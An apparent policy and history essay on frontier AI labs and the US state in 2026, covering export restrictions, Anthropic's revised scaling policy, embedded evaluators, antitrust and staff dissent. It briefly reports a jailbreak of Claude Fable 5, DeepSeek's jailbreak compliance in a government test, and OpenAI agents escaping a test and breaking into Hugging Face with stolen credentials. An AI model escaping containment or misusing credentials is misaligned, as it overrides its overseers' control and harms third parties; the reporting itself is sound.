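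Yet in June 2026 the same administration restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to help them find software flaws. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

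The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organizations, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI also temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

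The state made the labs more cautious about releases than they had planned to be. It used export controls, which are meant to keep goods and technology from foreigners, and had no public standard for how safe a model had to be. Officials who choose a model's customers one by one can also reward friends and punish critics. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, though the finding about Fable 5 gave the Commerce Department a reason to act that was unrelated to the lawsuits.

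A scheduled test before release would probably have been less disruptive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei called that same month for mandatory pre-release tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, replied in August that "a DMV for AI" would create long queues and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). Queues are a reasonable worry with an agency as small as CAISI. But the June episode suggests that the government may intervene even without a testing law, and a ban after launch hurts customers who already rely on the model.

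### Testers with new names

The US center opened as the AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The change matched the administration's wider message. In 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

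When the British institute changed its name, the government said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That was a loss for people who worry about discrimination. The change seems to have done little harm to the institute's work on catastrophic risks, judging by its output since. Its work on hacking and weapons covers many of the same dangers as labs' safety frameworks.

The redirection went further in the United States. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The finding was a useful warning to anyone planning to use DeepSeek's models, and excellent publicity for American labs. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent because anyone can download its models, but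 it could examine American labs' models before release only if the labs agreed.

Testers know they need a lab's consent to examine its next model, which gives them a reason to soften their findings even if the lab makes no threat. A lab that dislikes an institute's report can give it less time or shallower access to the next model. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, and the UK institute's December report was not gentle.

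Security agencies have a further conflict of interest. The National Security Agency helps decide which models the government tests, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has reasons to value the hacking ability it is judging. It may be excellent at assessing how dangerous a model is and still be poorly placed to judge whether anyone should build it.

### Anthropic's rewritten framework

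Anthropic published the first major safety framework in September 2023, promising to pause if a model became more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on February 24, 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update so far.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
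|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor can show strong safety and it cannot yet match them |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Requirements that Anthropic had to meet whatever other labs did | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
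| Planned improvements | A means of meeting the requirements | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The two conditions for a delay do not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was worried about. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause the scaling" of models, so it dropped the promise rather than narrowing it. That decision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had signed and which had no exception for careless rivals.

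Some of the new duties are improvements. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that other labs' models are just as risky, its board and a separate trust must now approve the risk report. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a report if it covers a model able to double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Unlike the old promise, which limited what Anthropic could do, these rules help outsiders see what it is doing.

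Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. For example, Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that it could help someone make a weapon, and slower laboratory trials ended only after newer models had arrived. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little on safety. Third, a single company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

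Security is the best argument for revising the framework and a good one for partnership with the state, because no company can be expected to fend off a foreign intelligence service alone. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic also gave up the option of stopping, since a lab can always decline to train a model it can't protect.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason for withdrawing the promise. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The policy argues that if careful labs pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but Anthropic conceded in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of competitive harm that might come later.

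Critics saw this as a matter of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi asked how far the company had broken its word, and noted that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. A goal can be more sensible than a rigid rule written three years earlier, but employees, customers and legislators who relied on the rule did so because it was supposed to hold even when the company found it inconvenient.

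Anthropic had already loosened its policy. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand, and it put that level into effect later that month. Anthropic argued that such insiders added little to the risk from the models in question. Even so, weakening a requirement days before it takes effect sets a bad precedent. By July 8, 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4.

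### Did the government cause the change?

There is no sign that Pete Hegseth's department asked for any change to the rules on pausing, although the timing looks suspicious. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. But his demand concerned usage limits, and Anthropic refused it two days later. A rewrite of this size must also have taken much longer than a day.

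Competition explains Anthropic's new policy better than the military partnership does. The policy covers Anthropic's models in general, not just those for defense customers. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, two months before its first Pentagon award, when it said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The two labs had very different relations with the Pentagon, but they loosened the same kind of promise and gave the same reason.

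The government may still have contributed to the weakening of safety commitments by not acting. A law that bound every lab would have removed the danger of falling behind a careless rival. Anthropic's complaint about missing regulation is convenient for Anthropic, but it is consistent with the company's earlier support for SB 53 and its requests for federal rules. The same complaint would be much less credible from labs that told officials regulation would hand victory to China. No internal documents are public, so the government's inaction is only a plausible cause.

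### Permission to slow down

In an essay published in September 2026, Amodei argued that labs must slow AI development. He proposed that labs admit evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States try to coordinate with China. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss safety.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. A company may delay its own product, but competitors who agree to delay theirs are restricting what customers can buy, and a good motive doesn't necessarily make the agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule by which engineers refused to bid against each other on price, rejecting their defense that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*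 that the law might also prevent a coordinated pause in AI development.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim seems weak if public statements are the main evidence, because executives can share an opinion without making an agreement. But the lawsuit makes Amodei's worry harder to dismiss, since company lawyers will now be nervous about any meeting to discuss a slowdown.

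Others doubt that the labs need a waiver. Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is the better first step because regulators could use it to clarify that labs may share information about dangerous flaws, without letting four companies decide among themselves how fast their customers get better products. A statute that set the pace for everyone would remove the need for an agreement between labs.

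A slowdown would also protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere but still thinks the industry shouldn't police itself.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had already postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

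Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both can be right, because Anthropic gives up a good part of its lead while smaller-scale research and the other labs' work continue. The difference between the two figures is the strongest argument for involving the state, because it suggests that one lab's delay gives everyone else little extra time.

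But the delay also weakens Anthropic's February argument that it could not promise to stop alone. Nine months later, it stopped one important activity alone, without a waiver or a law. The delay is voluntary and short, so it shows only that a leading lab can exercise some restraint. A promise to pause for as long as safety requires could set a lab back far more.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay by Anthropic's chief executive that announced the delay, also proposed federal legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the labs. It would also limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors and govern the pace of frontier development generally.

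### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has started on one of these measures without a law requiring it. In October it announced that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

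| | Government institutes | Private evaluators inside labs |
|---|---|---|
| What they know that others don't | Classified information about weapons and foreign threats | How the lab trains, monitors and uses its models from day to day |
| Usual access | Particular models, often near release | Continuous at Anthropic, within an agreed scope at OpenAI |
| Control over publication | The government, within its agreements with the lab | The evaluator, subject to the lab's redactions |
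| Power to make a lab act | None of their own, but other parts of the state have some | None, apart from publicity |

Evaluators inside a lab can check promises about its conduct more easily than a government tester who receives a finished model. The tester can measure the model's skill at hacking, but cannot easily see whether staff ignored a warning during training or whether the lab uses a more dangerous model internally. Many of the worst risks may arise before release, when a lab relies on its unreleased models for research. Private evaluators are less useful for nuclear questions, because they have no more right to see nuclear secrets than the lab does.

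Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners matter because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right, because METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to stop. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which matters to a company that markets itself as careful. But Anthropic decided how much access to give METR, and no law requires it to keep providing that access.

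Private and government testing would work better together. A legislature could give private evaluators a right of access that labs cannot withdraw, and require the evaluators to report serious findings to a public body with the power to act. The EU already has much of that power, and an evaluator who works inside a lab all year could tell the Commission where to look.

Even then, evaluators would depend heavily on the lab's employees, who know which results worried their colleagues and which tests the company decided not to run. Evaluators working inside the lab will learn much less if those employees are afraid to talk. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says the company objected to how the researcher communicated with METR, although OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns.

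## Researchers' freedom to choose, publish, object and leave

No government told OpenAI to dismiss the three safety researchers. The company was exercising institutional autonomy, the power to run its own affairs. Researcher autonomy is the freedom of individual researchers to choose problems, publish, object and leave without serious penalty. A lab can have a lot of institutional autonomy while giving its researchers little autonomy.

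Nobody questioned the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's "autonomy" when the Nazi regime reorganized German science policy in 1934 and 1935. Hachtmann puts the word in quotation marks because it meant only nominal organizational independence, which did not show how far the Society had become part of the Nazi system. Freedom inside the Society also depended on rank. Under the Harnack principle, named after its first president, the Society built each institute around one eminent director, who chose the problems and the staff, so a junior chemist might have no say over what the work was for even if the institute governed itself.

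Serving a government can also give researchers more freedom, as Mehrtens observed of scientists whose skills the Nazi state needed. Colleagues who lost their posts in 1933 did not share this benefit, so a partnership may give some researchers more freedom while others lose theirs.

### The dispute over American physics

American physics after 1945 is a good test of researchers' freedom in a democracy, because the armed forces paid for nearly all of it but forced nobody to take the money. Kaiser (2020), in the MIT lecture *Cold War Classroom*, cites the historian Paul Forman's figures, which show that the military supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954.

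In a 1987 article, Forman argued that military funding changed what physicists studied and what they admired. His main case was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser and its forerunner, the maser. The armed forces wanted shorter radio waves for radar and better clocks for navigation, and physicists who had worked on radar during the war knew how to help. Charles Townes, whose group built the first maser in 1954, worked in a Columbia University laboratory that the armed forces jointly funded.

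Townes built the maser without being ordered to. Forman called physicists' freedom "the illusion of autonomy". He argued that they chose freely among problems that military needs had made prominent, and came to prize clever devices over a deeper understanding of nature.

The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), replied that the money could not have diverted physics from an undistorted course, because physics had always depended on patrons with their own interests. His main evidence was growth. By the late 1940s the US government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mainly through defense agencies, and the Korean War permanently raised that figure. Particle physics flourished despite having no obvious military use, as did microelectronics, which had many. Most physicists were content with the arrangement.

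The historian Zuoyue Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, tested the two views on a particle accelerator at Stanford. In April 1957 Stanford's physicists asked for $78 million to build a machine two miles long, and justified it almost entirely by its value to their field. They would take money from any of three agencies but privately preferred the Navy's research office, which tended to leave universities more autonomy. The physicists could design the machine they wanted because officials had a political reason to pay for it. The Atomic Energy Commission justified its accelerators to Congress as part of the contest with the Soviet Union.

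Later research has partly supported each side. In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), the historian Joan Bromberg drew on physicists' papers from the fields Forman had chosen and found that the people who built military devices were working on fundamental questions at the same time. On the other side, Physics Today describes a 2015 article in which Benjamin Wilson traced the field of nonlinear optics to the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers.

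Stuart Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) extended Forman's argument from research to teaching. Leslie found that military contracts influenced which laboratories MIT and Stanford built and what they taught engineers. After protests in 1969, both universities gave up large laboratories that did classified work. The laboratories continued as independent organizations, so the protests had much less effect on military research than on the universities.

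Naomi Oreskes' *Science on a Mission* (2021), a history of oceanography, answers Kevles best because it identifies things that scientists failed to learn. The US Navy paid for studies of how sound and water move in the deep ocean, where submarines hide, and was much less interested in marine life. In the 1990s oceanographers proposed to measure global warming by sending loud sounds across the Pacific. The oceanographers had no good answer when the public asked what the noise would do to whales.

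Kevles is right that there is no neutral physics to use as a baseline. But Forman's claim can hold without one, since historians can compare the effects of different patrons. A different patron might well have paid somebody to study Oreskes' question about whales.

### What each view predicts for AI labs

| | If Forman is right | If Kevles is right |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Military problems grow and other work loses staff and computing power | Military problems grow and most other work grows too |
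| Standards | Researchers come to admire what officials can use | Researchers judge good work much as before |
| Surveys of staff | People feel free even though the agenda has moved | People feel free and their projects bear this out |

Kevles and Forman both expect researchers to feel free, so asking researchers whether they do will not show which historian is right. Head counts can also mislead. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 researchers to 1,300 after signing a defense contract, and the number working on defense problems rises from 50 to 200. Kevles could point out that the number doing other work has also grown, from 950 to 1,100. Forman could reply that the defense share has tripled, from 5% to about 15%.

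Comparing the lab with a similar one that had no contract would help more. If the second lab went from 950 people working on other problems to 1,250, the first would probably have had about 150 more researchers on such problems without its contract. To test this properly, historians would need records that labs keep private, showing staff and computing time by project and, above all, the proposals that managers turned down.

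The military paid for nearly all academic physics, while Anthropic's defense contract was a minor source of the company's funds. If money directs research as Forman described, investors and business customers direct AI labs far more than the Pentagon does.

### Secrecy and clearances

Classified work limits researchers' choice of problems because only people with a security clearance may do it. With rare exceptions, the US government gives clearances only to citizens, and many researchers at American labs are citizens of other countries. Oreskes describes an early case from the Second World War, when the Navy refused a clearance to Harald Sverdrup, the Norwegian director of the Scripps oceanographic institution and the leading oceanographer in the country, partly because he had relatives in occupied Norway. He therefore could not take part in secret oceanographic research.

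Clearances also restrict what people may write. Anyone cleared for the most sensitive intelligence agrees to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their life. A safety researcher who finds a flaw in a classified system may be unable to publish it or even warn colleagues in the same office.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect military interest to restrict AI research more widely, through publication blackouts, travel restrictions and university labs that work under classification rules. They also worry that defense-funded programs will absorb civilian researchers who have no clear way to opt out. They give no evidence that any frontier lab has suffered these harms, but the export order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, makes their prediction easier to believe. A similar order that applied to a lab's staff could shut some researchers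 out of their own projects.

So far, commercial secrecy has kept more AI research out of print than military secrecy has. In March 2023, ten months before it dropped its ban on military work, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition as well as safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024, partly because the company's reviews had made it hard to publish on subjects he thought important.

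### Objecting

The best-known protest inside an AI company was over Project Maven, the Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the objections contributed to this decision and that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

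Google's staff had unusual reasons to expect management to listen. The founders had encouraged employees to question authority and told investors in 2004 that Google would not become a conventional company. Terry Winograd, Larry Page's former graduate adviser, told Fortune that this image made Google "much more prone to this kind of uprising."

Later protests at Google went less well. Kowitt (2019) reported in April that employees were accusing the company of "a culture of retaliation" against people who spoke out. In June 2020 more than 1,600 employees asked Pichai to stop selling technology to the police, according to Fortune (2020), and Google refused. More than 600 employees announced a union in January 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021), but it had no legal right to bargain for the workforce. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the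 Israeli government.

Nearly 200 Google DeepMind staff signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. After Google deleted its pledge on weapons in 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of the lab's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union. A recognized union could bargain over more than pay and would be much harder to ignore than a letter, but 300 people were well short of a majority.

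Staff at rivals Google and OpenAI signed the February 2026 letter "We Will Not Be Divided". The signers believed the Pentagon was using each lab's fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They asked both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). On the evening of February 26, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, some of them anonymous. By March 10 it had nearly 900, less than 0.5% of the two companies' combined staff, though most Google employees do not work on AI.

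The signers were only partly right about the problem. OpenAI knew where Anthropic stood and still signed its own deal. Knowing each other's positions doesn't help companies much when the first to give in gets the contract.

More than 100 of Google's AI staff sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same two limits as Anthropic, The Decoder reported. Dean was sympathetic, and in March he joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity, and Google continued to negotiate with the Pentagon.

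In April more than 560 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. The signers included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so the military could use Gemini for surveillance or autonomous weapons without employees finding out. Anthropic's experience supports their argument, because the company could not see what the department asked Claude to do. Google signed its agreement anyway. Further protests will now be harder because staff cannot object to uses they don't know about.

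"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. It does not call on any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later.

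Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped write the petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition is therefore poor evidence that staff can defy their managers. In the end 394 OpenAI employees signed it, many times the number who had signed the February letter when signatures were first counted. Some of the difference must reflect alarm at OpenAI's agents, which had broken into another company's servers that month. But people also sign more readily when their chief scientist has signed and the petition asks nothing of their employer.

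### Leaving

In March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. Kalinowski said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got." Public resignations over military work have been rare, even though AI researchers can find another job more easily than almost anyone. Many may approve of the work or think it tolerable, and others leave without giving a reason.

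Money also discourages people from leaving in protest. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Under its documents, those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms, Altman apologized and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

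California does not enforce clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. Britain does if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed paid waits of up to a year on some of its staff, which is a long time to be away from AI research. In the United States, a foreign researcher on the common H-1B visa usually has 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor. Neither the British waits nor the visa rule is specific to military work, but both make it harder to resign over a military contract.

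### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. Around the end of September, a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three employees: Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programs.

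OpenAI said it had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

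Each of the three gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

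Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter of October 8 to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the company was making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was talking to other companies about keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he told his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

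The public evidence does not settle who is right. Wang's admission that she opened the email makes her account more credible, but it also confirms that she did something OpenAI could object to. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but its silence leaves other employees unable to tell what the three did wrong. People who don't know exactly what a rule forbids tend to avoid anything close to it. That would discourage safety researchers from talking to outsiders even if every dismissal was justified.

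The three also feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened. OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators include METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni helped found.

The dismissals show how little protection a researcher has when a lab no longer trusts them. The dispute concerned an outside evaluator, not a government, and nobody has produced evidence that any official asked for the dismissals or that military work played a part. Without such evidence, the case does not show that a partnership with the state reduced researchers' freedom.

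### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a law forbids it. Three laws matter most to staff at frontier labs.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff at frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | A specific danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with power to act |
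| The defense contractor whistleblower law | Employees of defense contractors | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or danger to the public connected with a contract | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials and courts, among others |
| The Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of companies with publicly traded shares | Fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress and supervisors |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, but its protection from retaliation is narrow. A product engineer who notices a danger may not count as safety staff, and the act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

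A defense contract gives a lab's employees some extra protection, because they become defense contractor staff. An employee who finds that the military is using a model illegally can report this to an inspector general. But the law has exceptions for intelligence agencies, and employees may share classified information only with people who have the right clearance. Anthropic's employees gained the third kind of protection when the company went public in November. If Anthropic misled investors about its safety work, an employee could report that as fraud.

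None of the three laws lists private evaluators such as METR, or journalists, as people an employee may report to. A researcher in Korbak's position therefore probably has to rely on the company's own policies. As labs invite more evaluators inside, legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a broader federal law for AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but it also mainly covered reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company.

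These laws protect people who report dangers or lawbreaking. They do little for a researcher who refuses to work on a lawful weapon or joins a protest against a lawful customer. US labor law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it usually doesn't cover protests over a company's choice of customers.

### When staff have changed a decision

| Case | What staff wanted | What the company did |
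|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | An end to the contract | Let the contract run out |
| Google, police sales, 2020 | An end to the sales | Refused |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The return of Sam Altman | Reinstated him within five days |
| Google, Israeli contract, 2024 | An end to the contract | Kept it and fired about 50 people |
| OpenAI, Pentagon deal, 2026 | No mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Signed, then tightened the surveillance clause |
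| Google, classified work, 2026 | Refusal of all classified work | Signed |

The table leaves out objections that succeeded in private, since outsiders seldom hear about a contract that a lab quietly turned down. It therefore probably understates staff influence.

OpenAI's staff had by far the most power in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. They also stood to make a great deal of money from a planned share sale that Altman's dismissal had put at risk. They used their power to overrule a board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors, so staff power doesn't always favor caution.

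The Maven protesters had a smaller version of the same advantages. Leaked emails valued Google's first contract at about $15 million, although managers hoped for much more later. Losing scarce AI researchers could easily have cost Google more than that. By 2026 labs had much more to gain from military work, and they had seen from Anthropic's designation what could happen to a lab that refused. A few hundred signatures therefore mattered much less, especially when few signers threatened to leave.

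Staff pressure may have helped persuade OpenAI to amend its Pentagon deal within days, but customers and the press were also criticizing the company that weekend.

Even the staff's clear success in 2018 changed only Google's conduct, not the Pentagon's, because other companies did the work. To change what the military can get, staff would have to succeed at every capable lab at about the same time, and before the labs sign, while staff can still find out what the contract is for.

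## How far the historical comparison holds

Google's staff in 2018 could petition their chief executive, talk to reporters and move to a rival, while chemists at a Kaiser Wilhelm institute in 1936 could do little of this. Differences this large may limit how much the Society's history can teach us about AI labs.

Ash holds that alliances between experts and the state can arise in democracies as well as dictatorships. This could mean that the mechanism recurs, in which experts offer a government useful work, the government returns money or status, and each side grows more dependent on the other. It could also mean that the moral outcome recurs, so that a lab that courts its government is on the way to complicity in crimes.

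Good evidence supports the first reading. The Society began its secret army work under a democratic republic, and American physicists took military money freely after 1945. Ash notes that scientists in many countries mobilized themselves for weapons projects in the First World War. Six of the Society's institutes date from those years. In 1990 the Max Planck Society helped extend West German research into the former East and asked for new public money in return.

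The second reading has very little support, because the same mechanism produced poison gas in one case and a new institute for the history of science in another. The Nazi regime had lifted ethical limits on research, and Heim and colleagues note that the limits its leading scientists still met were usually shortages of materials or money. The outcome therefore depends mainly on what a government wants and which rules it keeps, and nobody can infer either from a lab having approached its government first.

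### Why use this case at all

Any comparison with National Socialism may seem to prejudge the matter. A reader who has just learned that Telschow invited a Nazi minister to supper will not look at an AI executive's dinner in Washington with an open mind. The usual defense of the comparison is that historians have studied this case more thoroughly than any comparable one. The Max Planck Society's research program alone produced 17 volumes, and its historians could read the kind of letters and minutes that AI labs will probably keep private for decades.

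This is a good reason to look for concepts in the German case, but it doesn't show that they fit any other. A simple safeguard is to repeat each argument with American physicists in place of German ones. If an argument is persuasive only when the scientists work for Hitler, it depends on his regime and doesn't carry over to other states. The claim that each bargain makes the next refusal harder passes this test, since Bethe's career illustrates it about as well as Telschow's.

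Historical comparisons can also do harm. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that lab leaders who liken AI to nuclear weapons strengthen the case for state control of their own companies. When the comparison is to Nazi science, the people who most need the warning will take it as an insult.

### Which way the differences cut

Courts and a free press make a lab's position much stronger than the Society's was after 1933. Anthropic sued the government and won one of its two cases, and journalists obtained the labs' 2025 contracts through a lawsuit. These protections are weaker for classified work. The Weimar Republic also had courts, critical newspapers and an elected parliament, and the Society still hid its army projects.

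The labs also have an advantage in private capital, which far exceeds their income from defense contracts, but only while it lasts. Inflation dried up the Society's private donations, and from 1921 the state made up the loss. Private funding later recovered somewhat but did not reverse the shift toward state funding. A collapse in AI shares could push labs toward state funding too.

Competition among labs makes their limits more fragile, because the Department of War could replace Anthropic far more easily than the German army could have replaced the Society's institutes. But researchers benefit from competition, since they can change employers.

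Unlike the Society, which had no consumers, frontier labs have hundreds of millions, who can switch to another chatbot in a minute. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days of a public outcry. But consumers mostly react to news, so they can protect a commitment that makes headlines, while very few of them will notice a change in the small print of a safety framework.

Foreign money is a weaker restraint than it looks. Sachse (2009), in *What Research, to What End?*, records that the American Rockefeller Foundation gave the Society considerable sums until the late 1930s. It took care not to support Ernst Rüdin, the eugenicist who ran the psychiatry institute, and funded only two of his colleagues who were critical of the Nazis. But it also financed a new physics institute despite criticism in the American press, and the German army took over that institute for nuclear research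 soon after the war began.

AI labs' foreign customers have more leverage than a charity, because they can take their business elsewhere. The Cairo Review expects some of them to adopt Chinese models that anyone can download if Washington keeps interfering with access to American ones. But they would be leaving because the supply was unreliable, and a foreign bank that depends on Claude may not care whether Anthropic has a rule about autonomous weapons.

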